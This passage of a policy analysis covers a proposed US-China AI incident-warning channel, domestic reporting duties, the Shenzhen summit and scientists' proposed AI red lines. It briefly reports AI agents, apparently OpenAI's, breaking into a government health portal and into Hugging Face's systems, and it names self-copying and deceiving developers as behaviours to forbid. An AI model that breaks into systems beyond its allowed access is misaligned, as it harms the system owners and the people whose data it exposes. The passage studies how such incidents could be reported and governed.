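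The United States and China will also have to define "incident". Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House did not define it. Before the summit, American officials had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, says it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

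The administration quickly limited expectations. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States has also asked the G20, a group of major economies, not to govern AI.

In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had led the preparatory talks, described a somewhat wider agenda. He said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in charge (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This was what he hoped the talks would cover, and not yet an agreement.

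### Why a warning channel needs domestic reporting

A government can warn a rival about an incident only if it knows about the incident itself. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that each country would first have to oblige its large AI developers to report serious incidents at home. The two governments would also need to agree how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. In practice, a warning would pass through three stages:

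1. A developer discovers the incident and reports it to its own government.
2. Officials check whether it is serious enough to pass on.
3. Technical staff, perhaps at an existing safety institute, warn their counterparts and answer questions.

This is a small-scale example of the staged argument, because a national rule supplies the information that an international promise depends on. Triolo's example of a likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. Such a break-in has already happened across borders. Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

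In the July attack on Hugging Face, the agents began breaking in on 11 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that they were probably its own. If the victim had been a Chinese company and the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline had applied from that day, OpenAI would have had to report to the American government by 23 July, 12 days after the attack began. Under California's 15-day deadline, the report could have arrived as late as 4 August, and it would have gone to a state office first. A direct line between Washington and Beijing would not have sped up either report. The warning would have come much faster if OpenAI had been required to monitor its agents more closely.

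Nuclear accidents offer a precedent. In April 1986 Swedish instruments detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union admitted the accident. Five months later governments adopted a binding convention that requires a country to promptly tell others the time, place and nature of any accident that could spread radiation to them. AI has no equivalent of fallout that instruments abroad would reliably detect, so other countries depend more on what the developer and its government disclose.

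Experts disagree somewhat about what the AI channel should cover. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson separates accidents during research from deliberate attacks. She thinks anything that affects control of nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly.

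A government can give some warnings without a domestic reporting law, because intelligence agencies may discover an incident, a company may volunteer the information, or the victim may announce it, as Hugging Face did. But without a law, the government is least likely to learn of the incidents a company most wants to hide, and its rival can't tell whether silence means that nothing has happened.

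Reporting laws also don't ensure that a government will pass on what it learns. A detailed warning could show a rival what a new model can do or where a network is weak. Triolo thinks the channel could be useful even in times of tension, but that whether it lasts will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. They might start with a notice giving only the time, the systems affected and a contact, then share more if the first exchanges go well.

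The two governments have reversed Triolo's order by promising the channel before the United States had a federal reporting duty. The promise could still help domestic regulation, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention led its members to pass laws on company reporting. Trump could support a narrow reporting law to carry out his agreement with Xi, even though he opposes most other rules.

### The Shenzhen meeting

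Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and wanted AI to remain under human control. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship. Xinhua's account does not mention a formal session of the AI dialogue that both governments had promised for November.

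Trump told the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, though he also said "we have to be careful". Back in Washington the next day, he announced at a press conference that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not explain what the guardrails would be or when the governments would negotiate them. He also said at the press conference, "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

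Bessent gave a more specific account on television that day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him saying the leaders had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the interview he spoke only of launching a "major military operation". The first version would require a person to take part whenever a drone chose a target, while the second would allow a commander to order an attack and let the drones choose the targets.

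VOA did not find the understanding in any written statement released after the talks. The leaders could have written it down, since Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen that same day on reducing nuclear risks. The 2024 Lima statement covered only nuclear weapons, but both governments put it in writing. The understanding Bessent described would cover much more, but Chinese officers can't be held to it because only an American minister has reported it.

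Even a written rule would need to define "involved". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington research group, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless the limits were clear. For example, an officer with ten seconds to approve a computer's choice is involved but may not be making the decision.

None of this restricts how either country trains its models. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, thought the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the two countries could agree to. In his view, China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes both sides reluctant to make concessions. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade,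 tech disputes linger*.

### What Beijing wants from the talks

Chinese officials have been more willing than American officials to endorse international AI governance. After the May summit, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said the two countries should work together to promote AI's development and improve its governance. China's public statements usually combine these aims, so Beijing's support for governance does not imply support for slower development.

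Xi also links safety to American policy. At the White House in September, he said the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, Hindustan Times reports in *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. Export controls are the most obvious example of such guarding. The November rule on rented chips came out three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, The Straits Times reports in *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

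Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington seemed to want the two countries to manage risks jointly while it kept its technological lead. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American laboratories had to stay ahead, which supports this reading. If the Chinese government sees the talks this way, it could still accept a warning channel, which would require few concessions. It would have less reason to accept limits on training that left its companies permanently behind, and would probably ask for relief from chip controls in return.

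### Proposals from Chinese and Western scientists

Chinese and Western scientists have agreed on more than their governments have. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have brought senior researchers from both sides together since 2023. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the researchers recommended red lines that no AI system should cross, including copying itself without human approval, helping to build weapons of mass destruction and deceiving its developers.

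Their statement also described how governments could enforce these limits, using an approach very close to the staged one. Each country would immediately require developers to register models and training runs above a certain level of compute or capability. National regulators would then adopt matching requirements. Countries would gain access to global markets only if an international audit found that their domestic rules met the common standard. This resembles the jurisdictional certification plan that Trager and colleagues published the year before.

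The signatories included Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China, who have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Their agreement suggests that technical experts in the two countries can understand the problem in much the same way. The agreement could not bind either government, and more than two years later neither the United States nor China requires developers to register large training runs.
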